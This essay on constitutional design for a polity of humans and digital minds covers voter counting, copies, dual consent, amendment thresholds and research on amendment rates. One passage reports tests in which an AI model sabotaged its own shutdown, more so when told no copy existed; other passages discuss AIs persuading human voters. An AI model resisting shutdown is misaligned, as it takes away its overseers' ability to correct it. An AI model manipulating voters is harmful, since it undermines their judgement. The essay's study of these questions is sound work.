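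Neither developers nor digital voters should appoint these guardians alone. Developers may own the wards, and digital voters may compete with the wards for hardware, since Shulman and Bostrom expect there to be economic pressure to erase "obsolete" minds and replace them with more productive ones.

Guardians could also watch for minds that someone is keeping off the roll. Rawls counted children as members because they have the capacity for the moral powers, even before they develop it. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that an AI's potential might raise its moral status, and that a system that only needs a safety limit removed has more potential than one that needs far more computing power. A company could hold a system just below the voting standard for years, so the system's guardian should be able to ask for an independent assessment.

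### What counts as one voter

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI agent fix a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap models to look at nearby networks. Three months later the FBI visits the householder because something in this swarm used a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the small models no longer exist, and it is unclear whether the householder had employed one agent, eighteen or several dozen.

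Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity from thick identity. *Thin identity* ties each action by an AI to a human who may have to answer for it. *Thick identity* sorts AI systems into distinct, lasting agents with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agent itself. They illustrate thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty, whose goals rather than bodies determine whether the law should count them as one agent or two. Suppose Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But if both twins are happy whenever either gets what she wants, the law has to punish both, as though they were one.

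Those goals are difficult to identify in AI systems. An agent may combine models from several companies, and its owners may gradually replace every part of it. Two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals, and nobody can reliably determine a model's goals from its internal workings.

There is a little evidence about how models respond to having copies. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when the instructions mentioned shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when told that no other copy of them existed. Some models may treat a surviving copy as a partial substitute for themselves, but their response to a change in wording is weak support for giving a whole family of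 copies one vote.

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or *A-corp*, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An AI manager would hold a secure digital key to the A-corp and could issue limited permissions to other AIs, such as authority to spend up to $100. This solves thin identity, because every action can be traced to a registered owner. Thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything, so managers have a reason to share control only with AIs that share their goals, and badly organised A-corps will run out of resources. Those that survive should each act like a single agent.

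Arbel and colleagues designed their scheme for liability, and it leaves the power to vote and to regulate AI with humans. An A-corp would make a poor voter, partly because the owner who makes it accountable could pressure its vote by threatening to take its assets or wind it up. Owners could also register more A-corps to get more votes. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage needless A-corps, but if each one came with a vote, owners could buy votes by paying those costs.

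Counting by goals also gives the wrong answer in an election, because shared goals do not determine who has a claim to be heard. A thousand humans who want exactly the same thing still get a thousand votes. A court can, however, use shared goals to decide whom to penalise.

Other units have problems too. Shiller notes that one model on one cluster of chips might provide conversation for a hundred virtual friends. Shiller counts each friend separately because the forecast is about the roles that AI systems fill in people's lives. Counting this way, Shiller thinks there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. An electoral roll that used the same unit would let a company create voters by signing up customers, but counting models instead might force a hundred friends with separate memories and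 attachments to share one ballot.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask how many votes a mind should have if it can split and merge at will, and leave the question open. A drafter may do better to look for a rule under which nobody gains votes by changing the number of minds than to keep looking for the true number.

### Copying in a small electorate

Suppose there are ten humans and ten digital minds, and each side decides by simple majority. Four of the digital minds, the Xs, run the same program and want an amendment that everyone else opposes. They then make twenty copies of themselves, which also want it.

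| Share of the vote held by the Xs | Before copying | After copying, one vote each | After copying, shared votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled vote | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Digital constituency | 4 of 10 (40%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Human constituency | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

If each copy has a vote, the Xs win a pooled vote. Under dual consent their amendment still fails, because the human vote has not changed. Dual consent does not protect the other six digital minds in the same way. Their share of the digital constituency falls from a majority to a fifth, so the Xs can give digital consent without them, or block a change that all six and every human want.

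Separate counting also makes the digital side easier to capture. The Xs need to make only three copies to outnumber the other six digital minds. In a pooled vote they would need to make thirteen, because they would have to outnumber the humans as well.

As one remedy, Shulman and Bostrom suggest requiring the creator of duplicates to share its voting power with them. The last column of the table applies this rule. The twenty-four Xs still have four votes between them, or a sixth of a vote each, so they gain nothing by copying.

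This works well for voluntary, exact copies, but it needs changes for other cases. Suppose a thief steals the file of a digital mind that opposes an amendment, makes 99 copies and alters them to support it. If all hundred minds share one vote, the victim keeps only 1% of it and the thief's copies get the rest. Copying should therefore reduce the original's vote only if the original agreed to it. Bostrom and Shulman accept that the law might limit the political power of copies that come from illegal mass replication, even if they have the same moral status as other minds. This disadvantages copies that had no part in the theft, but giving them full votes would reward the thief.

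Copies also grow apart, so after twenty years a copy may disagree with its original about everything and still have only a fraction of a vote. The law could let that fraction grow with time, but then anyone willing to wait could still gain extra votes by making copies.

Merging raises the reverse problem. If two independent voters become one mind, giving it one vote penalises them for merging, while giving it two makes it count for more than an unmerged voter. Two votes fits the sharing rule better, since neither copying nor merging would then change the total number of votes.

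The largest gap in a limit on copies is that a company can train a thousand slightly different minds instead. None of them is strictly a duplicate, and the company has no vote of its own for them to share. Closing the roll on the day someone proposes an amendment would stop a company from making voters in response, but not from building up a stock of them beforehand. The rules therefore need to limit makers as well as copies.

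### Emulated humans and people with digital parts

Bostrom and Shulman think that a person could survive as an emulation of her brain, much as she might wake from a coma. If they are right, a dying woman who has her brain emulated remains the same person. Moving her to the digital roll would remove her from the human constituency because she had found a way to stay alive.

But if she stays on the human roll and each of her copies has a vote, just over 8 billion copies could outvote all the other humans in the example settlement. The sharing rule would prevent that, but emulations need not die of old age. After several generations of people had moved to hardware, emulations, who don't need food, might outnumber living humans on the human roll and hold most of the human veto, even if nobody had made an extra copy.

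Her interests also suggest that she belongs on the digital roll. She depends on electricity and chips, someone could delete her, and a shortage of farmland no longer threatens her life. Her strongest tie to the human side may be her family, which matters, but protecting that tie is not the purpose of the human veto. The digital roll therefore seems the better default, as long as she keeps her property and other personal rights when she moves.

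For people with digital parts, whether anyone could copy the whole person is a better test of membership than a percentage of brain tissue, which would be arbitrary. Copying is the main reason for counting the two groups separately, so someone with a memory implant and a living brain belongs on the human roll, however much hardware she carries. This also partly explains why a digital mind that has never copied itself is still counted separately, since the rule depends on what it could do, or what somebody else could do to it, and not on anything it has done.

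### What happened to the "Others" in Bosnia

Even a sensible line will leave some people feeling that they belong on neither side, and they can be shut out of political office, as in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The country's constitution, which dates from the 1995 peace agreement, names three "constituent peoples", the Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs, and classes everyone else as "Others". According to the European Court of Human Rights, the Others include members of ethnic minorities and people who declare no group for reasons such as mixed parentage or intermarriage. Only members of the three constituent peoples can sit in the House of Peoples, parliament's second chamber, or on the three-member Presidency.

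Dervo Sejdić is Roma and Jakob Finci is Jewish. Neither declared himself a member of a constituent people, so neither could stand for these offices, although Finci had run the state's civil service agency and become its ambassador to Switzerland. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in their favour in *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* in December 2009. Bardutzky's *The Strasbourg Court on the Dayton Constitution* records that the Court found discrimination in breach of the European Convention on Human Rights.

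The Court extended this reasoning over the next decade. According to 50 Shades of Federalism's *The Discrimination of the "Others" in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, it ruled in 2014 for Zornić, who identified only as a citizen, and in 2016 for Šlaku, an Albanian. It also found violations in the cases of Pilav, a Bosniac living in mainly Serb Republika Srpska, and Pudarić, a Serb living in the Federation, the country's other main region. Both belonged to constituent peoples but were excluded because of where they lived.

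All of these people wanted to stand for office, but Slaven Kovačević complained as a voter. Only residents of the Federation can elect the Bosniac and Croat members of the two bodies, while residents of Republika Srpska elect the Serb members (Euronews, 2023). Kovačević said these rules stopped him from voting for the candidates who best represented his views, and a chamber of the Court agreed in August 2023.

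The Grand Chamber, the Court's highest panel, threw out Kovačević's case in June 2025. It required a sufficiently direct link between the rules and harm to him as a voter, and treated his complaint as abstract criticism of the law (*Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, 2025). Law and Pluralism's *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* lists abuse of the right to apply as another ground.

Commentators disagree about how much this changes. Strasbourg Observers (2025), a legal blog, stresses the difference between the right to stand, which was at issue in *Sejdić and Finci*, and the right to vote. Verfassungsblog's *A Fallen Curtain and Open Questions* (2025), published before the Court gave its detailed reasons, warns that the decision could undo the earlier rulings against strict ethnic quotas. But the Court found the application inadmissible without finding the electoral rules fair.

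Applying these cases to a human–digital settlement is an inference, because the Court was protecting humans under a human treaty. Still, a person whom a dual-consent rule left off both rolls could not vote at all, so she would have a stronger complaint than Kovačević, who could vote but not for everyone he wanted.

People excluded from voting rolls also have trouble getting the rules changed. Strategic Analysis' *The European Court of Human Rights' core critique of Bosnia and Herzegovina's electoral system* reports that complying with the court's judgments would take constitutional amendments, which need two-thirds of parliament, and that the ruling parties had failed to agree on them. Dual consent could create the same problem if both constituencies must approve changes to the membership rules, since either may prefer a smaller roll. The settlement should therefore put every eligible voter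 on one roll from the start and let a court place anyone the registrars miss, without an amendment.

### Assigned or chosen membership

Letting people choose their own constituency would avoid official inspections of their brains and bodies. It would also respect someone like Zornić, who does not want an official to tell her what she is. But it would also let members of the larger group take over the smaller group's roll. In the example settlement, just over 8 billion digital minds, only about 11% of the digital population, could register as human and form a majority of the human roll. At an earlier stage, with a million digital minds, slightly more than a million humans could do the same to the digital roll.

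Bosnia has had a milder version of this dispute. Voters in the Federation can choose whether to vote for the Bosniac or the Croat member of the Presidency, whatever their own background. Croat parties have long complained that Bosniac voters elected Željko Komšić to the Croat seat.

In New Zealand, voters of Māori descent can register on either the Māori roll or the general roll, but other voters cannot join the Māori roll, and nobody can switch rolls in the three months before a general election. A similar dual-consent rule would assign most voters to the human or digital constituency by whether anyone could copy them. Only borderline voters, such as a person with half her brain running on replaceable hardware, would get a choice. They would have to make it before anyone proposed an amendment.

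Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise the more radical possibility that humans and artificial persons could live under separate constitutions, with individuals able to opt in to the other side's. That might suit two societies that rarely meet, but it would not help much with a single settlement over shared resources, because one vote there affects everybody.

Adding a third constituency for people who reject both labels would create a third veto, and a few thousand people might then block a change that billions on both sides wanted. It is better to make the labels matter less. Officials can assign voters to a roll for counting purposes without asking them to declare an identity. If the constituencies elect delegates to negotiate amendments, they should be free to elect anyone they like. The digital side might want a human lawyer, which Bosnia's approach would not allow.

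### Voters built to agree

Even if the count is fair, the digital vote is no real check on humans who can build digital minds that vote as they want. In a version of the earlier example where nobody is copied, six of the ten humans want to abolish deletion reviews, and all ten digital minds are against it. The six humans own a data centre, so they build eleven new digital minds that will vote for whatever their makers want. The six humans now in effect control both votes, and the amendment passes by 6 to 4 among humans and 11 to 10 among digital minds, even though all ten original digital minds vote against it.

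A developer could reach the same position without meaning to. Shiller expects that, in the median case, most digital minds will be consumer products with personalities, such as virtual friends, secretaries and game characters. Companies have good reason to make such products agreeable. If one company's products had most of the digital votes and shared the company's outlook, that company would hold the digital veto.

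Shulman and Bostrom nevertheless make a case for their supermajority of digital minds, which would be built to uphold the settlement and would design the next generation to want the same. They point out that societies already protect groups with expensive needs, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family, and think the case is stronger if digital minds would themselves endorse protecting humans.

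They worry that a designer who engineers consent bypasses the mind's judgement, but they offer two replies. First, a human child has a natural default that parents can leave alone, but a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, and might reasonably choose ones with good results. Second, a child engineered to please her parents might suffer from guilt or suppressed desires, whereas a careful designer might give a digital mind a light preference for respecting humans that caused no inner conflict.

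The first reply matters for voting because no digital mind could ever consent if design alone made a preference invalid. But neither reply shows that an engineered vote protects the voter. A mind can be free of inner conflict because its makers removed every desire that might have led it to object. Bostrom and Shulman accept in their later paper that informed consent does not reliably protect AIs engineered to give it, even those as capable as a human adult. They also warn that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

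A better test is whether the mind can revise its preferences afterwards. Rawls's second power includes the ability to revise one's idea of a good life. A mind that starts out in favour of the settlement can give real consent if it could turn against the settlement on learning that it was getting a bad deal. If its makers have fixed its support so that no argument or experience could change it, the mind lacks part of what qualifies a mind to vote. Designers could also build minds that respect the result of a lawful vote without fixing how they will vote.

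This carries a risk for humans, because digital minds that can change their views about the settlement may one day reject it. The stable majority that Shulman and Bostrom had in mind would then be less stable. A drafter who cannot accept that risk should openly leave amendments to humans rather than hold a digital vote whose result is known in advance.

### Safeguards for the digital vote

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved state of a digital mind could approve or veto later changes to that mind after seeing their effects. An electoral law could ban changes to digital voters' motivations while an amendment is pending and use saved states to check suspicious cases. This would catch tampering with an existing mind, but not bias that its makers built in from the beginning, because every saved state would have the same bias.

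For those minds, a cap on each developer's share of the vote would do more. If no developer's products could cast more than 10% of the digital vote, at least six developers would have to act together to control a simple majority. The cap would also constrain a company that trains a thousand slightly different voters instead of copying one. Developers would try to evade it through subsidiaries, so registrars would need to know which humans were behind each company. The thin identity that Arbel and colleagues want for liability would help with this. The drawback is that ballots cast by a popular developer's products would count for less because of who made those voters.

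Secret ballots are harder to arrange for digital minds than for humans. Whoever controls a digital mind's hardware may be able to read its thoughts, alter them or threaten to switch it off. Digital voters might need to cast their ballots on machines their owners do not control. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital inspector that could search a private computer, report only whether it had found a crime and then discard its memories of everything else. Such an inspector could check for tampering without revealing how anyone voted, provided both constituencies trusted its code.

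### Human voters and AI persuasion

Humans did not choose their starting preferences either. Parents, schools and newspapers shape them, and human votes still count. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that powerful AIs, or people using them, might find humans easy to persuade, and that future neurotechnology could control human motives directly. A human vote obtained in these ways would be as defective as a vote from a mind built to agree.

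The test for both human and digital voters should therefore be whether they could still have changed their minds in response to good reasons. Ordinary campaigning passes, even when it is slanted. Secretly altering a voter's brain fails, and so would a system that found and exploited each person's psychological weaknesses until she gave in. Many cases will fall in between, and if an electoral court cancelled votes too readily, the losing side could use it to overturn results.

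Preventing manipulation is probably easier than proving it afterwards. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting people's exposure to extreme AI persuasion, including through special interfaces and "guardian" AIs that help people assess what other AIs tell them. For a ratification campaign, a settlement could require these protections and ban AI systems from posing as human voters. The guardians would need independent makers, because a company that supplied a voter's guardian would have another way to influence her.

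Companion AIs may influence human voters more than campaign messages do. Shiller points out that conversation with peers strongly affects what people believe, so digital minds that people talk to regularly could give their makers considerable social control. One company might then supply both many of the digital voters and the AI friends whom human voters consult about how to vote. Dual consent would still require two majorities, but that company could influence both. The cap on developers should therefore be paired with a limit on their influence over human voters, such as a rule that no company's AI systems may campaign among human voters if its products already hold a large share of the digital vote.

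## Setting the thresholds, with worked numbers

The drafter has to decide how many votes an amendment needs on each of the two electoral rolls. We assume for now that everybody in the example settlement votes, which means 8 billion humans and 72 billion digital minds.

### Why a high pooled threshold is a poor substitute

The simplest way to protect humans would be to keep a pooled vote and raise its threshold. A simple majority takes just over 40 billion of the 80 billion votes, so the 72 billion digital minds can pass an amendment alone if about 55.6% of them support it. A two-thirds threshold takes about 53.3 billion votes, or 74.1% of digital minds. Since digital minds are 90% of the voters, only a threshold above 90% guarantees that at least one human supports an amendment. Only a threshold above 95% guarantees that most humans do, because all the digital votes plus half the human votes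 come to 76 billion, which is 95%.

A threshold that high gives many groups besides humans a veto. About 5.6% of digital minds, or 4 billion, could block an amendment that everyone else wanted. One developer could block every amendment while staying well within the 10% cap on its products' share of the digital vote.

Like any pooled threshold, this one would also stop protecting humans as the digital population grew, in this case after two doublings. A pooled threshold guarantees that a majority of humans support an amendment only if it exceeds 1 − *h*/2, where *h* is the human share of all voters. The threshold would therefore have to keep rising as *h* fell, and each rise would let a smaller fraction of digital minds veto an amendment.

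### Thresholds for two separate votes

Under dual consent, the number of votes one side needs to approve an amendment does not depend on the size of the other side. The table gives the smallest group on each side that can block an amendment.

| Threshold on each side | Humans needed to block | As a share of all voters | Digital minds needed to block | As a share of all voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
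| More than half | 4 billion | 5% | 36 billion | 45% |
| Two-thirds | just over 2.7 billion | 3.3% | just over 24 billion | 30% |
| Three-quarters | just over 2 billion | 2.5% | just over 18 billion | 22.5% |

With simple majorities, half of all humans, who make up only 5% of voters, can block an amendment. With two-thirds majorities, just over a third of humans can. In either case, one human vote has the blocking power of nine digital votes, or eighteen if the digital population doubled. Some constitutions combine separate counts with a pooled one, as Canada's does with its population threshold, but one would not help humans here because they are so few.

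The same threshold can also be harder for one side to meet than for the other. If 70% of digital minds were copies that still agreed about everything, they could meet a two-thirds threshold on their own. Eight billion people with different religions, incomes and governments would find it much harder to reach two-thirds. The drafter could therefore set a higher threshold for the digital side, which would also give other digital minds more protection from the copies.

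Full turnout is unrealistic, at least for humans, so the rule has to specify whether a threshold applies to votes cast or to everyone on the roll. Suppose 60% of humans vote. If an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes cast, just over 20% of all humans can block it. If it needs two-thirds of the whole roll, it fails even if every voter supports it. Counting votes cast is safer if people hope to be able to amend the constitution, perhaps with a minimum turnout so that a tiny minority cannot give one side's consent.

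### The frozen range

Once a drafter knows who can block an amendment, the next step is to predict which amendments they will block. The political scientist George Tsebelis's theory of veto players helps with this. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo, and *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* (2025) applies the idea to constitutions. Under any amendment rule, there are some provisions that nobody can change, given what the voters currently want. Tsebelis calls these the constitution's *core*. When the dispute is over a single quantity, the core is a *frozen range*, the set of existing arrangements where any change would leave at least one veto player worse off.

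Suppose humans would most like a 20% share of resources and digital minds would most like humans to have 2%. Treat each side as a single voter for the moment, and assume it prefers shares closer to its favourite figure. If the human share is now 10%, digital minds will veto any increase and humans will veto any cut. The same is true of every figure between 2% and 20%, so if the settlement had started at 3% or 19%, neither side could have changed it by lawful amendment.

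Suppose the human share is 30%, which is outside the frozen range, and both sides want it lower. (Humans might think that such a large share breeds resentment, or that they cannot use it all.) Humans will accept any share between 10% and 30%, because it would be closer to their preferred 20% than the current share is. Digital minds will accept any cut. The outcome then depends on who writes the proposal. Humans would propose 20%. Digital minds, if they could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, would propose a little over 10%, and humans would accept because it is slightly better for them than 30%. Both results are inside the frozen range, so the losing side could not reverse them later.

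The power to draft amendments is therefore worth almost ten percentage points in this case. Tsebelis similarly argues that whoever writes a referendum question can choose their favourite of the options voters prefer to the status quo. If several proposers compete, their proposals move towards what voters want. The constitution's drafter could therefore let both constituencies propose rival amendments. The assumption about distance also matters, because people who fear having too little more than having too much would refuse 11% and hold out for more.

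Voters' preferences can also change. Suppose the human share is 10%, in the middle of the frozen range, and then humans come to believe that 5% is enough. The frozen range shrinks to between 2% and 5%, which no longer includes the existing 10%. If humans draft the amendment, they will propose 5%. If digital minds draft it, they can propose 2% and get exactly what they want, because humans who favour 5% would rather have 2% than 10%.

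That result is good if humans changed their minds for good reasons, perhaps because the economy had grown so much that 5% was plenty, but bad if AI companions talked them into it. The dual-consent rule works the same way in both cases, so the limits on AI persuasion matter as much as the threshold.

### What a higher threshold adds

A supermajority gives some protection against a sudden swing in opinion. Tsebelis imagines seven legislators arranged from left to right, numbered 1 to 7. If an amendment needs five votes, nobody can change a provision that lies between the positions of legislators 3 and 5. If it needs six, the protected range extends from legislator 2 to legislator 6. Legislators 3 to 7 then move right, some of them very far, while 1 and 2 stay put. Under the five-vote rule, the constitution can move right only as far as legislator 3 has moved. Under the six-vote rule, it cannot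 move at all, because legislator 2 has to agree and has not moved.

Real constituencies are divided in the same way, so treating each as a single voter hides part of a threshold's effect. Suppose humans' favourite figures for the human share are spread evenly from 10% to 30%, and digital minds' from 0% to 4%. The middle human still wants 20% and the middle digital mind 2%, but each rule now freezes a different range.

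| Rule | Human shares that nobody can change |
|---|---|
| Pooled simple majority | 2.2% only |
| Pooled two-thirds | 1.5% to 3.0% |
| Dual simple majorities | 2.0% to 20.0% |
| Dual two-thirds | 1.3% to 23.3% |

If both groups must approve by two-thirds, a cut needs two-thirds of humans to want a smaller share than they have, which happens only when their share is above 23.3%. Nearly all the protection for humans in this example comes from counting the votes separately. Raising the thresholds from a half to two-thirds adds only about three percentage points at the top of the range. It would add more if human opinion were more divided.

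A pooled simple majority rule may not keep the constitution fixed when more than one issue is at stake. Tsebelis shows that when voters disagree along two dimensions, a majority can often be found to replace any position with another. A united digital majority would be stable, but a divided one might keep rewriting the constitution as its alliances shifted.

Tsebelis also derives two rules that hold whatever the voters want. Requiring another body's approval never makes a constitution easier to amend, and offering an alternative procedure never makes it harder. Either change may have no effect, though. If humans and digital minds both wanted a 10% human share, requiring consent from both would freeze no more than requiring it from one. A provision outside the frozen range may still survive for decades because nobody proposes changing it.

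### Using a second issue to free a blocked change

A change that one side would block if it were proposed alone may pass as part of a package. Suppose the human share is 10%, deletion reviews take 60 days, and each side scores two proposed changes on its own scale of gains and losses.

| Proposal | Humans | Digital minds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the human share to 8% | −2 | +2 | Humans block it |
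| Shorten deletion reviews to 30 days | +3 | −1 | Digital minds block it |
| Both changes together | +1 | +1 | Passes |

The shorter review compensates humans for the smaller share. Each side looks only at its own column, so nobody has to compare a human's gain with a digital mind's loss. The trade works because humans badly want shorter reviews and digital minds object to them only mildly. If digital minds scored the shorter review at −3, the package would leave them worse off and they would veto it. They could then offer humans something else, such as money.

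The theory behind the frozen range assumes that the parties can enforce their agreements, which is a large assumption here. If the cut to 8% took effect immediately but the shorter reviews needed a further vote, digital minds could keep the cut and block the shorter reviews. Both changes should therefore be in one amendment and take effect on the same day. Even this does not fully protect humans if whoever runs the reviews can quietly let them take 60 days again.

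Packages also have a drawback. Once voters expect side payments, a side that has no objection to a change may pretend to object so that it gets something in return for its consent.

### The cost of being overruled and the cost of agreeing

The arithmetic above doesn't determine which threshold is best. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a way to choose. They considered a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up. If few people have to agree, others will often impose decisions she dislikes. This burden falls as the threshold rises and disappears at unanimity, where she can veto anything harmful. But the burden of reaching agreement grows with the threshold, steeply so near unanimity, when every remaining voter can demand concessions. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two burdens.

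In a simple model, let *q* be the share of voters who must agree, *a* the expected harm from letting anyone change the settlement alone, and *b* the burden of getting everyone to agree. Suppose the harm from being overruled is *a*(1 − *q*)² and the burden of reaching agreement is *bq*². Their sum is smallest when *q* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* and *b* are equal, the best threshold is one half. If *a* is twice *b*, it is two-thirds, and if *a* is nine times *b*, it is 90%. The squares are only for convenience, and nobody has measured *a* or *b* for a human–digital settlement.

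Buchanan and Tullock concluded that simple majority is one possible threshold among many, with no special status. A decision that could ruin people should require a higher threshold than one about street lighting. This seems right for a founding settlement, because its terms include rules on who may delete whom.

Separate counting complicates their advice, however. The main danger of a pooled vote for a human is that digital minds will overrule humans as a group. A human veto removes most of that danger without any supermajority. Other humans could still outvote her, but that is an ordinary risk in a democracy. The case for a two-thirds threshold is therefore weaker within each constituency than in a pooled vote.

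Reaching agreement may also be much harder for one side than the other. A billion recent copies of one mind could settle their position almost at once, while humans would need months of campaigning. Those months would feel much longer to fast digital minds, so each extra requirement on the human side would be a greater burden on them than on humans.

### The mathematical case for simple majority

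A theorem from 1969 points the other way from Buchanan and Tullock. The political scientist Douglas Rae proposed it, and Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, supplied the proof. It concerns a voter who must choose how many votes a proposal should need, and who wants the outcome to match her own vote as often as possible. Simple majority is the best choice if three assumptions hold:

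- She has no more reason than anyone else to expect to be in the minority.
- People vote independently of one another, and each is equally likely to support a given proposal.
- She thinks it equally bad when a proposal she opposes passes and when a proposal she supports fails.

Suppose 48 billion of the 80 billion voters support an amendment and 32 billion oppose it. Someone who could turn out to be any of the 80 billion has a 40% chance of being disappointed if it passes and a 60% chance if it fails. In every vote, her chance of disappointment is lower if the larger side wins, so majority rule disappoints her least often.

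Humans in the example settlement cannot make the first two assumptions. If each side votes as a bloc, a human knows in advance that she will lose every pooled vote on which the two sides disagree. The theorem's conclusion still holds for someone who does not know whether she will be human or digital. She would have a 90% chance of being digital, and a pooled vote would disappoint her least often.

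The weaker point is the assumption that all disappointments are equally bad. Take the proposal to halve the human share from 10% to 5%. The average human and the average digital mind start with equal resources, and the change leaves the human with 50% less and the digital mind with about 5.6% more. Each human loses nine times what each digital mind gains, but there are nine times as many digital minds, so total resources are unchanged. But one person's loss of half their resources usually outweighs the combined benefit to nine others who each gain a little. If well-being rises with the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling is worth the same, the human losses are about 1.4 times the digital gains.

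A person who did not know which kind of mind she would be could then reasonably want a human veto over this amendment. This result depends on humans and digital minds benefiting similarly from resources. If digital minds were super-beneficiaries, who get far more well-being from each unit of resources, the gains could easily exceed the losses, and the same reasoning would count against the veto.

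### The objection that vetoes favour the status quo

The political scientist Anthony McGann has argued that supermajority rules do not protect minorities in general. They protect a minority that likes the existing terms and make change harder for one that needs it. Suppose the deletion clause has a loophole that lets owners delete digital minds without a real review. Under dual simple majorities, the victims need the support of just over 4 billion humans to close it. Under dual two-thirds, they need more than 5.3 billion, so a higher threshold meant to protect the weak makes the loophole harder to close.

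McGann also thinks simple majority rule protects minorities better than its critics suppose, because a losing group can often tempt part of the winning coalition to change sides. This argument is less reassuring if the majority might consist largely of copies of one mind. Like Madison's argument for variety, it depends on members of the majority having different interests, which copies may lack.

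In *Counting the Many*, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues that supermajority rules fail to give each person's judgement equal respect. Under a two-thirds rule, for example, one opponent cancels out two supporters. She thinks delays and repeated deliberation are better ways to make a majority think carefully before changing a constitution.

Both objections to supermajorities also apply to dual consent. In the example, a human share of 10% survives because it was there first. If it had to compete with 11% or 9%, it would not win both constituencies' support. This advantage needs a justification, and the best one is that both sides accepted the existing terms under fair conditions. If they did not, the rule may be protecting an unjust starting point.

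The status quo objection does not defeat separate counting, because a pooled vote would leave humans with no protection against a united digital majority. The objection is stronger against adding supermajorities to separate counting. In the earlier example, two-thirds thresholds widened the frozen range by only a few points, and they would let a third of either side keep an unfair term in place. A drafter could instead require simple majorities on both sides in two votes, a few years apart. This would guard against a brief swing in human opinion, the main danger a supermajority addresses, without letting a third of either side block a change permanently. It would protect less against persuasion that lasted for years.

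### Whether formal difficulty predicts change

All these calculations assume that amendment rules affect how often people amend constitutions. Lutz (1994), in *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, found that they do, after examining every amendment in the 50 US states since 1776 and checking the patterns against 32 national constitutions. An equation based on a constitution's length and the difficulty of amending it could predict amendment rates close to the real ones. But *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (Tsebelis 2021) reports that another researcher later failed to apply Lutz's index of difficulty to new countries.

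Tom Ginsburg and James Melton challenged the whole approach in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014). They used data on 790 current and past constitutions to test several features of the rules, including the size of the required majority and the number of bodies that had to approve. They also tested *amendment culture*, their term for shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. Nobody had surveyed those attitudes across countries, so they measured them by how often each country had amended its previous constitution.

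The rules had no statistically significant effect, and higher voting thresholds were associated with more amendments. The previous constitution's amendment rate was a better predictor. The number of bodies that must approve was the only procedural feature associated with amendments in the expected direction. Dual consent adds an approving body, so this is some support for expecting it to matter, but weak support because the result was not statistically significant.

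Critics have attacked the measure of culture in particular. Xenophon Contiades and Alkmene Fotiadou argue in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016) that counting amendments cannot capture a culture. They agree that context matters and cite Greece, where a general election must fall between two parliamentary votes on an amendment. The election was supposed to give the people a larger role, but Greek voters normally choose a party for other reasons.

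In *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* (2025), Tsebelis points out that most of the countries he checked kept equally strict amendment rules when they replaced their constitutions, so a steady amendment rate might come from steady rules. He also simulated data in which one rule and the past amendment rate each had a true effect of 0.8. With 100 cases, the usual statistical method estimated the rule's effect at only 0.10 and the past rate's at 0.98. Ginsburg and Melton's method can therefore hide a real effect of the rules, although the simulation cannot establish that it did so in their data. Danko Tarabar and Andrew Young, in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* (2021), studied up to 128 constitutional episodes in 54 countries and found that the past rate was no longer a reliable predictor once they included other measures of national culture.

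Tsebelis built his own index for 94 democracies, leaving out dictatorships because their governments may ignore the constitution. The index is roughly the sum of the thresholds of all the elected bodies that must approve an amendment, so a simple majority vote adds 0.5. He found that rigid constitutions have few amendments, while flexible ones may have many or few. When rigidity was one standard deviation higher, amendment frequency was about a third of a standard deviation lower, which is a modest effect. The connection was clearer for important amendments than for trivial ones.

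Applying the index to a human–digital settlement is an inference. If each constituency counts as one approving body, dual simple majorities score 1.0 and dual two-thirds majorities score 1.33, towards the top of the range for existing democracies. A pooled vote with a 95% threshold scores 0.95, almost the same as dual simple majorities. But 5.6% of digital minds can block an amendment under the pooled rule and not under dual simple majorities. The index measures difficulty and not who can block, which the two sides would care about most.

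*Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* (Blake, Cozza and colleagues, 2023) suggests that both camps are partly right. The study compared 57 democracies using opinion surveys and followed 80 over time. Rigid rules made amendments less frequent, but political trust and civic activism made them more frequent and could offset the effect of the rules. India and Spain have similarly flexible constitutions by Tsebelis's measure, yet India's amendment rate is more than ten times Spain's. Blake and colleagues think one reason may be that Indians have much more confidence in their government, courts and parties.

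If the same holds between humans and digital minds, low trust could make even dual simple majorities very hard to meet. Blake and colleagues also looked separately at the two stages of amendment in US states between 1987 and 2009. Whether a legislature needed two-thirds or a simple majority made no clear difference to how many amendments it proposed, but the referendum rules did affect how many amendments voters ratified. Thresholds are therefore more likely to matter in the ratifying votes, where a dual-consent rule puts both of its thresholds.

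## Deciding which changes need both consents

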